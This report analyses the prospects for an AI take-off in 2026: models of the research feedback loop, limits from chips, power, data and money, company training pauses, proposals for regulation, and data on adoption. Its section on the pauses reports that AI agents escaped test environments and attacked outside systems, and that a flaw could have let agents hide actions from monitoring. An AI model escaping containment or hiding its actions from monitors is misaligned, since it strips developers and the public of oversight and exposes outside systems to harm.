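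He calls the time needed to complete one round the *generation time*. Whether growth can become infinite depends on how fast this time shrinks, and surprisingly little on the gain per round. In one of his examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* as long as the first, and the gains per round grow faster than any ordinary exponential. Capability still never becomes infinite, because the total time the rounds take grows without limit. If the rounds shrink only slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and even small and diminishing gains can add up to infinity.

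The generation time probably has a minimum. Suppose each round doubles the efficiency of the software, the first round takes six months, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last. Without a minimum, efficiency would become infinite in month 30. If no round can take less than a month, the acceleration ends around month 26, after nine doublings. From then on growth is only exponential, but efficiency still doubles every month, or increases about 4,000-fold a year.

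Ord thinks a take-off might go through several phases. Progress starts exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each round of research, and becomes exponential again at machine speed. Finally it levels off as the AI approaches some limit, which might come from the design of its chips, its training data or its neural network. That limit could be well below the greatest intelligence physically possible. Such a take-off would never meet the strictest definition of an intelligence explosion, but Ord does not find this reassuring. If AI only made research ten times as fast, with no runaway acceleration, companies would still make a decade of progress every year.

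### Why the 2026 models disagree

Four works from 2026 reach results that look contradictory.

| Work | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI as useful as in spring 2026, returns to research of 1, fixed training compute | The loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, and higher output pays for more research | A singularity within six years |
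| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Every round of improvement takes time | No infinite growth unless the rounds shrink rapidly towards zero |
| Naam | Current data, with diminishing returns at every step | The loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself |

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the returns to research, which they put at 1. The second is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much the index rises when software becomes more efficient. From Epoch's data, they estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so one point takes a gain of roughly 15 percent. With returns of 1, the loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

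To see how near AI was to that threshold, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Sonnet came out in February 2025, and used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview as the later figure:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percent per point

On these numbers, the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it applies to people's work, which is only part of research. Redwood Research's rough conversion turns it into a 1.75-fold gain for research as a whole. That gives only 3.5 percent per point, so the loop would have to be about 4.4 times stronger. This is close to the lower end of Naam's range, so the choice of uplift figure may explain much of the gap between the two estimates.

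Davidson and colleagues reach a much more dramatic result because they ask what would happen after AI had taken over software research, when a loop that is too weak today could be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues propose a way to check this but don't have the data to complete it. They cite research from 2023 which implies that a gain of one index point is worth as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. The effect on research as a whole depends on how much of the research budget goes to running those workers.

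| Share of research spending on AI workers | Gain in research effort per index point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.5 to 3 percent | 5 to 10 times |
| 50 percent | 7.5 to 15 percent | 1 to 2 times |
| 100 percent | 15 to 30 percent | It would be at or above the threshold |

The table is a rough calculation from old estimates, and the last row is an extreme case, since a company also has to pay for computing power to run experiments. Still, it shows how both results can be right, because a small share of AI labour gives a multiple like Naam's, while complete automation puts the loop near or above the threshold. The companies have not published the actual share. OpenAI reported in July that the part of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting level, so the current level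 is unknown.

Naam would not accept that automation closes the gap, because he expects diminishing returns to remain at every step of the loop. He therefore disagrees with Davidson and colleagues partly about λ and β, and better data on the share of AI labour would not settle that disagreement.

The six-year result also includes the feedback loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. A software loop with only 0.8 of the necessary strength would fade if it were the only loop, but if the economic loop added 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of model but left the economic loops out of their calculation, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

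Ord objects to the word "singularity". Models like Davidson and colleagues' treat improvement as continuous, so they allow the rounds to become infinitely short. The six years are therefore best read as the time by which the model would no longer describe reality, probably after a very large rise in capability.

### What METR's finding changes

METR's report replaces a self-reported uplift with an estimate of how much AI speeds up progress at one company, which seems to make the measured loop weaker. METR's figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast over a year in which its models gained about 29 points on the company's own index. If all of that effect developed during the year, the speed-up grew by about 2 percent per point, though the two indices are not identical. If λ is below 1, research effort has to rise by more than progress does. With λ at 0.6, effort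 would rise by about 3 percent per point, still far below the threshold of 15 percent.

Staff reports give a less clear answer. The uplift staff reported rose from 4 for Mythos Preview in April to about 12 for the best unreleased model in October. If the models gained 7 points in those six months, in line with the industry's trend, the uplift grew by 16 percent per point, just above the threshold. If they gained about 14.5 points, as they would have at the pace METR found for Anthropic, it grew by less than 8 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The numbers come from different surveys with small or informal samples, so they can't show whether Anthropic is above the threshold.

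Averages over a year could also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their method for estimating the returns to research also assumes steady growth, and METR found that Anthropic's progress is no longer steady. An acceleration alone isn't enough to estimate λ/β, because software can improve faster either when effort grows faster or when the returns are better than previously thought. Anthropic also added computing power throughout the year, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to happen without that addition.

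The finding matters more for when AI might take over the research than for whether an explosion would follow. If AI already accounts for a large part of Anthropic's acceleration, the fully automated laboratory that Davidson and colleagues assume may be closer than it seemed in the spring. After reading the report, Davidson also changed his mind more about automation than about an explosion.

Ord shows that even accurate measurements of the present loop over a limited period cannot prove or rule out infinite growth, unless one already knows the form of the equation. If monthly growth rose from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every date, though the trend might look like the approach to a singularity. If progress is near the border between fading and accelerating, a measurement error could reverse the forecast. Mowshowitz warns that small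 changes in acceleration can dramatically change when events happen.

Companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI, and how these amounts change over time. The ideal experiment would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be expensive. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be much cheaper. Ord would also have companies report how long each round of pre-training and reinforcement learning takes, and suggests governments could require this.

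## Limits from compute, power, data, money and deliberate slowdown

Even a strong feedback loop needs chips, electricity, data and money, and people can decide to slow it down. METR saw no convincing evidence that shortages of compute or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. That judgement covers one company for one year, and larger shortages could come later.

A shortage that would stop explosive growth in the wider economy might only delay a software-driven take-off, because such a take-off could in principle happen on the chips a company already has.

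### Chips and training runs

For several years, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. In a 2025 discussion, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI expected this growth to slow, partly because new data centres take so long to build. Some of the growth had also come from longer training runs, which companies can't keep extending. A company that starts a run later can use better chips and algorithms, and it can't turn a model into a product until pre-training ends. Edelman thought three to six months was a reasonable length for a run. If runs stopped getting longer, she expected computing power to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year.

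| Yearly growth in training compute | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5.2 months | 125-fold | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 27-fold | 6.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 9.1 months | 16-fold | 7.5 years |

Edelman and her colleague Jaime Sevilla still thought the largest training run at the end of the decade could use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest runs of 2025. If compute tripled each year, runs would not reach that size until late 2031. Companies could partly close the gap by using more of their chips for a single run. Epoch AI believed xAI had trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000. Using all of them would have made the run at most two and a half times as large, and a company can make that jump only once.

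Chip sales in 2026 fit the slower rates. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue rose 106 percent in a year. If the price of a given level of performance still halves about every two and a half years, the computing power Nvidia sells is growing by a factor of

2.06 × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 2.7 a year

This figure is rough because some of the extra revenue may come from higher prices. Nvidia also depends on a few suppliers of specialised memory and chip packaging, which need years to build new factories.

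In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research, so strong demand can slow research in the short run, even though revenue from it pays for more chips later.

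### Experiments or ideas

Automated researchers could produce far more ideas than people do, but a company has to test those ideas, and tests need chips. Whether this would prevent a software take-off depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this with an equation such as

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour, E is the computing power for experiments, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. The table shows what happens to research output if E stays fixed and a company adds AI researchers.

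| Increase in research labour | Hard to replace experiments (ρ = −1) | In between (ρ close to 0) | Easier to replace experiments (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100-fold | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

In the first case, research becomes at most about twice as fast, even with unlimited brilliant researchers. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that AI capability and experimental compute may be strong complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other. They add that companies often use much of their compute for experiments.

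The opposing view is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more promising ones, stop failures early and learn more from small models. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory with a fixed set of chips could therefore each year run about 2.5 times as many GPT-2-level experiments as the year before. But this helps only if small experiments predict what will work in large models.

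Current data don't strongly support either side. OpenAI's use of AI grew much faster than its number of experiments, but either a shortage of chips or wasteful use of AI could explain that. In METR's NanoGPT test, the best AI achieved less than people would have with the same budget, so at that scale it seems to have lacked good ideas more than it lacked chips. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that the limit isn't severe yet, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with a hundred times as many researchers, which no company has tried.

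### Power

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Running constantly, a site that size would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 0.2 percent of American electricity consumption. The country can easily generate that much, but getting it to one place is difficult because a grid operator may need years to build the lines and substations.

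Power demand rises quickly if training runs keep growing. Suppose that each year training compute triples and chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient. The largest run would then need about 2.1 times as much power as the previous year's. A company that starts with one gigawatt would need nearly ten gigawatts three years later, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

Companies can avoid some of the delay by generating their own electricity, usually from gas, or by building where the grid has spare capacity. They can also spread training over several sites. This is easier for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, because many copies of a model can attempt tasks separately and exchange data less often. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the things that may restrict future compute growth. A company that already has a gigawatt can keep improving the software in its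 present data centre while a slow grid connection delays the next one.

### Data

How soon public text runs out depends partly on how fast compute grows. A common rule of thumb is that a company should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion, so the text it needs grows with the square root of compute. If compute triples each year, the company needs about 1.7 times as much text each year. If it had already used a tenth of all suitable text, it would run out in a little over four years, or in less than three if compute grew fivefold each year. A chip shortage would therefore postpone a text shortage, so forecasters should not simply add the two delays.

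Researchers disagree about how much running out of high-quality data would matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite work arguing that a shortage could hold AI back, as well as the opposing argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. OpenAI's perplexity scores support the more optimistic view, since they improved sharply in 2026 instead of levelling off. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks unknown new abilities may appear when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though that range is an extrapolation.

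Practice on problems with checkable answers can partly replace text as training data, but it needs much more compute because the model has to generate many attempts and learns only a little from each. For work that a computer can't check, such as running a laboratory or managing a building project, a company may need records of people doing the work, which take time to collect. Much AI research produces its own data as code and test results, so a shortage of data seems more likely to slow AI's spread to other fields than to stop a take-off in AI research.

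### Money

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77 percent higher than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, later raised their plans further.

The revenue of the leading AI developers is much smaller. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) relied on one. If both reports are right, their combined revenue was running at an annual rate of about $135 billion, less than a fifth of what the four technology giants planned to spend.

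The other four fifths won't necessarily be lost, because the technology giants also use their data centres for advertising, cloud services and their own AI products, and a data centre can earn money for several years. If what the $725 billion paid for lasted five years on average, the cost would be $145 billion a year, before electricity and other running costs. That is close to the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but each further year of investment adds to this cost.

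Anthropic has become less dependent on private investors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it had two consecutive profitable quarters before it went public. Its share sale on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But that would cover less than six weeks of the four giants' planned spending. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion.

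Profits could also be fragile, because companies sell some AI use very cheaply. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by thezvi, calculated that a customer on Anthropic's $200 monthly plan could use up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Anthropic's own costs are lower than that if it makes a profit at those prices, and most customers probably use much less than the limit. Still, the gap suggests how much revenue depends on generous pricing.

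Investment can't keep growing at this rate for many years. If the four companies' spending rose by 77 percent every year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029, or roughly 4 percent of the world's present output. Investors would fund that only if they expected enormous revenue, so the trend depends on AI becoming useful in much more of the economy.

If investors stopped paying for growth, companies would still have their existing chips. As a rough illustration, if training compute triples each year and better algorithms make it 2.5 times as effective each year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, or 56-fold in two years. The table shows how long the same increase would take if chip growth slowed or stopped.

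| Growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 56-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 7.5 times | 2 years |
| 2 times a year | 5 times | 2.5 years |
| None | 2.5 times | 4.4 years |

A moderate funding shortage would thus delay a milestone by months, and a complete stop would delay it by more than two years. The delay could be longer because algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. It could be shorter if AI sped up the search for better algorithms. A crash might also let the surviving companies buy chips cheaply from those that failed.

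### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, mostly after AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked or probed outside computer systems.

| Company | What it paused or cancelled | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
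| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Paused by late November |

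*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. OpenAI gave the dates in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of its own agents try to break out of restricted systems. The agents found unknown weaknesses and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse on safety tests, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months.

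Anthropic's delay in November had a different reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to meet a higher safety standard and that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

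The delay will probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all. When training begins, the company can use whatever its researchers have discovered in the meantime. The change in staffing may matter more, because its effect could outlast the pause if employees stay in their new roles. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

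These pauses were too short to show up in any public measure of progress. At the industry's recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 11 days of progress comes to about 0.4 points and six weeks to about 1.6, and one new model can easily add more than that. METR collected its Anthropic data before the pre-training delay, and found that progress had roughly doubled even though Anthropic had paused some of its reinforcement learning that summer.

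Between June and October, OpenAI's agents became reliable at longer tasks much more slowly than forecasters expected. But the two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of that period. Even if all progress had stopped on those days, the pauses would explain only a small part of the shortfall.

### Proposals to slow down

The pauses so far have gained only weeks. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for a longer slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development too fast for safety work to keep up, and OpenAI's escaped agents had convinced him that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage. He argues that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks today's models are capable enough to study, and that even an extra year or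 two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access. The second step is harder because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so companies may need government help to coordinate legally.

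Some of the pressure came from the companies' own staff. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals at a September staff meeting, after several employees resigned and former researchers issued widely shared warnings. A former Anthropic employee also published an open letter, which thezvi mentions in an early December roundup.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning these ideas into law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to show enough progress on safety before making their models more capable. The measure aimed most directly at a take-off is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its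 successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now.

A wait of this kind costs little while AI speeds up research only moderately, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast and the new one would double its speed. Waiting 14 days costs

14 × (1 − 1.7 / 2) ≈ 2 days

of progress at the new speed, and waiting 90 days costs about two weeks. But if the new model would make research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait costs about 75 days. The rule therefore has the largest effect when each model is a great improvement on the last, which is when a take-off would be most dangerous. It would also stop the time between generations from shrinking towards zero. However, the older model could still use the waiting period to find better algorithms.

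OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a level of capability that none will exceed until they can monitor their models better. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then argued that society should limit how far AI surpasses people, and that the limit could rise as safety improves. In The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", which shared rules would spread across the industry. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan names no starting limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty. The plan also relies partly on perplexity, which largely misses gains from reasoning.

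### Evaluators, the accord and the opposition

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to admit some. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes this but thinks neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Even limited access can reveal serious problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired its safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

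On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast a company can develop AI.

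Trump opposes a slowdown, as does Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters of Amodei's call. Their support is hard to interpret because each company can favour a joint slowdown and keep competing until one is agreed. Anthropic must also satisfy its shareholders. Its shares fell below their $83 issue price in the week before Amodei's second essay, then rose to about $101 on the day he published it. This is at least weak evidence that a short delay did not alarm investors.

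Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. thezvi thinks America's lead is large enough to allow more caution, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

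Other critics say Amodei is proposing too little. Karpf does not trust the industry to regulate itself, least of all a company he thinks is winning the race. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei also thinks voluntary measures are not enough, so he wants legislation.

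### Delaying a take-off or preventing one

Shortages of power and money would mainly delay a software take-off. They would slow the growth of computing power, so companies would take longer to develop AI that can do AI research. Once companies had it, the shortages would matter much less, if better software could keep improving the AI on existing chips. A lasting shortage would be a much greater obstacle to explosive growth in the wider economy, because building data centres and millions of robots takes both electricity and investment.

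If AI research depends strictly on experiments, a software take-off might be impossible, because the supply of chips would limit progress however good the automated researchers were. Progress could still be very fast, since the supply of computing power is doubling or tripling each year, but companies could not fit a decade of research into one year without far more chips.

A deliberate slowdown could delay a take-off or prevent one. If one company pauses, its rivals have time to catch up, and it can resume whenever it chooses. A binding limit could prevent a take-off for as long as governments enforced it on everyone capable of starting one. Enforcement would become harder as algorithms improved, because developers would need fewer chips to reach the same level of capability. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need about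 6,400 in three years, and inspectors could miss it much more easily.

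## How fast AI is adopted and what it does to output

People and firms are adopting AI faster than they adopted electricity, computers or the internet, but its effect on national output is still too small to measure with confidence. A take-off through the wider economy would require AI to raise output enough to pay for the next round of chips and data centres, which wide use alone does not guarantee. So far, AI has had a large effect on AI companies' revenue and the amount of code programmers write, but a much smaller effect on finished products, profits and productivity.

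### Revenue

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares, and US rules require an audit of the annual figures in a prospectus. Quarterly figures usually go unaudited, though the company is legally liable for them. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, about 12 times its 2024 revenue. The table shows the first three quarters of 2026.

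| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Growth if that pace lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144 percent | 35-fold |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47 percent | 4.7-fold |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed even in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, so customers' use of Claude grew somewhat faster than their spending. The slowdown has probably continued. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives outside estimates of annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. At that pace, revenue would multiply by about 2.3 in a year, which is still exceptionally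 fast for a company of this size.

Most of the growth seems to come from existing customers using Claude more, not from firms trying it for the first time. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports with unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue grew nearly 50 percent. A Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times published as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reports annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's plan.

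If revenue grew steadily by 50 percent a quarter and came to $10 billion in the third quarter, annualized revenue at the end of September would have been about $49 billion. The nearly $70 billion that Axios reported that month was therefore probably too high, unless its sources defined the measure differently. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic now take in roughly $130 billion a year, although they have calculated revenue in different ways.

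The Journal's sources blamed the stall largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI rated that model "High" for AI self-improvement, so a model can evidently be a milestone in automated research and still disappoint customers.

### Users and firms

OpenAI told investors in November that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies

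100 million / 0.085 ≈ 1.2 billion weekly users

or about one person in seven worldwide, four years after ChatGPT's release. A weekly user may ask only one question, so this measures how widely people use AI and not how much they rely on it.

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nine tenths, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, payment records from the financial company Ramp, and the US Census Bureau's survey. The latest Census figure in the table comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses.

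| Who collected the data | Whom it covers | What counts as adoption | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6 percent |
| Ramp | US businesses in its payment data | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | Small businesses from its own training programme | The owner reports using AI | 86 percent |
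| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90 percent |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American firm. The others give more weight to large companies or to businesses that were already likely to try new software. But the Census figure counts a firm with five employees as much as one with 5,000, so it understates the share of workers whose employers use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows from the Bureau's figures that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI.

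The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so its long-run trend is easy to misread. It used to ask whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function, which would include marketing or accounting. Under the old question, use at the largest firms appeared to fall in 2025, and The Economist, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, concluded that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy". Reported use started higher under the new question, partly because the wording changed.

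Since the change, the share of firms using AI has risen from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in under 11 months. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve through those two points, half of US firms will use AI by about the end of 2028, and 90 percent by 2033. That pace is fast for a business technology, but much slower than the growth in Anthropic's revenue. A relatively small number of heavy users account for much of the spending.

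McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. The agents may still have been useful without raising profits, because if all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

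Many firms have also barely changed how they work. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18 percent of businesses that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for an effect, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. He et al. (2026) tracked 802 developers and found that the amount of work they merged into a shared codebase roughly doubled. This is a measure of activity, so it doesn't show whether anyone ended up with more or better software.

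Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked further down the chain. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, while software releases rose by 30 percent and downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law could explain the gap between code and releases, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding was originally 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast. The whole job would then go

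1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3 times as fast

which would produce 30 percent more releases. The 36 percent is only the value that makes the numbers fit, but it is a plausible one.

The lack of a matching rise in downloads is harder to interpret. People have limited time for new programs, so a new release may take users from an old one. The extra releases may also be minor updates. But download counts miss the software that companies write for their own use, which may include some of the most valuable new code.

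Anthropic is an extreme case of internal AI use. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. That rise doesn't measure how much more productive AI made the staff, because over the first nine months of 2026 compute and infrastructure costs also rose more than fourfold and demand for the company's product soared.

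### Productivity

Economists usually look for the effect of a new technology in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This may not be a lasting acceleration, because quarterly figures are volatile and statisticians often revise them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), for example, revised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent.

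Productivity growth over a full year is a better guide, and it shows no sign of a take-off. It was 1.9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, as first reported in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and 2.1 percent a year later, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. AI may account for some of the difference, but ChatGPT only appeared about three years into the current period. Changes in working habits and in the mix of industries after the pandemic are other possible causes, and the national figures can't separate their effects from AI's.

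A large effect on output would be surprising at this stage, because the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is only about 0.1 percent of world output. Even if their products were worth ten times what customers pay, the benefit would be about 1 percent of world output, built up over several years. Ordinary revisions to output data could hide a gain of that size.

The official figures may also miss part of the benefit. The economist Chad Syverson expects substantial gains from AI but told the Kent Clark Center that early statistics will probably understate them. One possible reason is that firms first spend working hours reorganising, which produces nothing to sell. *The Jagged Boom* argues that people's lives will improve faster than GDP, because GDP largely ignores free services and saved time. This may well be true, but it doesn't help the argument for explosive growth much, because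 saved leisure time cannot pay for data centres.

### Jobs for young workers

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. AI is a plausible cause, because junior staff often do the well-defined tasks that it handles best.

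We can't tell from the gap alone how much of it AI caused. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. When firms stop hiring, young people suffer first because they don't yet have jobs. Some employers may also have cut junior posts because they expected AI to replace them, before it could. A stronger test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times and check whether junior hiring fell only after adoption. The gap also doesn't measure unemployment, since some of the people missing from these occupations will have found other jobs.

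Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find no widespread displacement, and other data are consistent with this. US layoffs changed little in September 2026, and 84 percent of AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey reported that AI had not changed their workforce. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, puts the share reporting AI-related job cuts at 2 percent.

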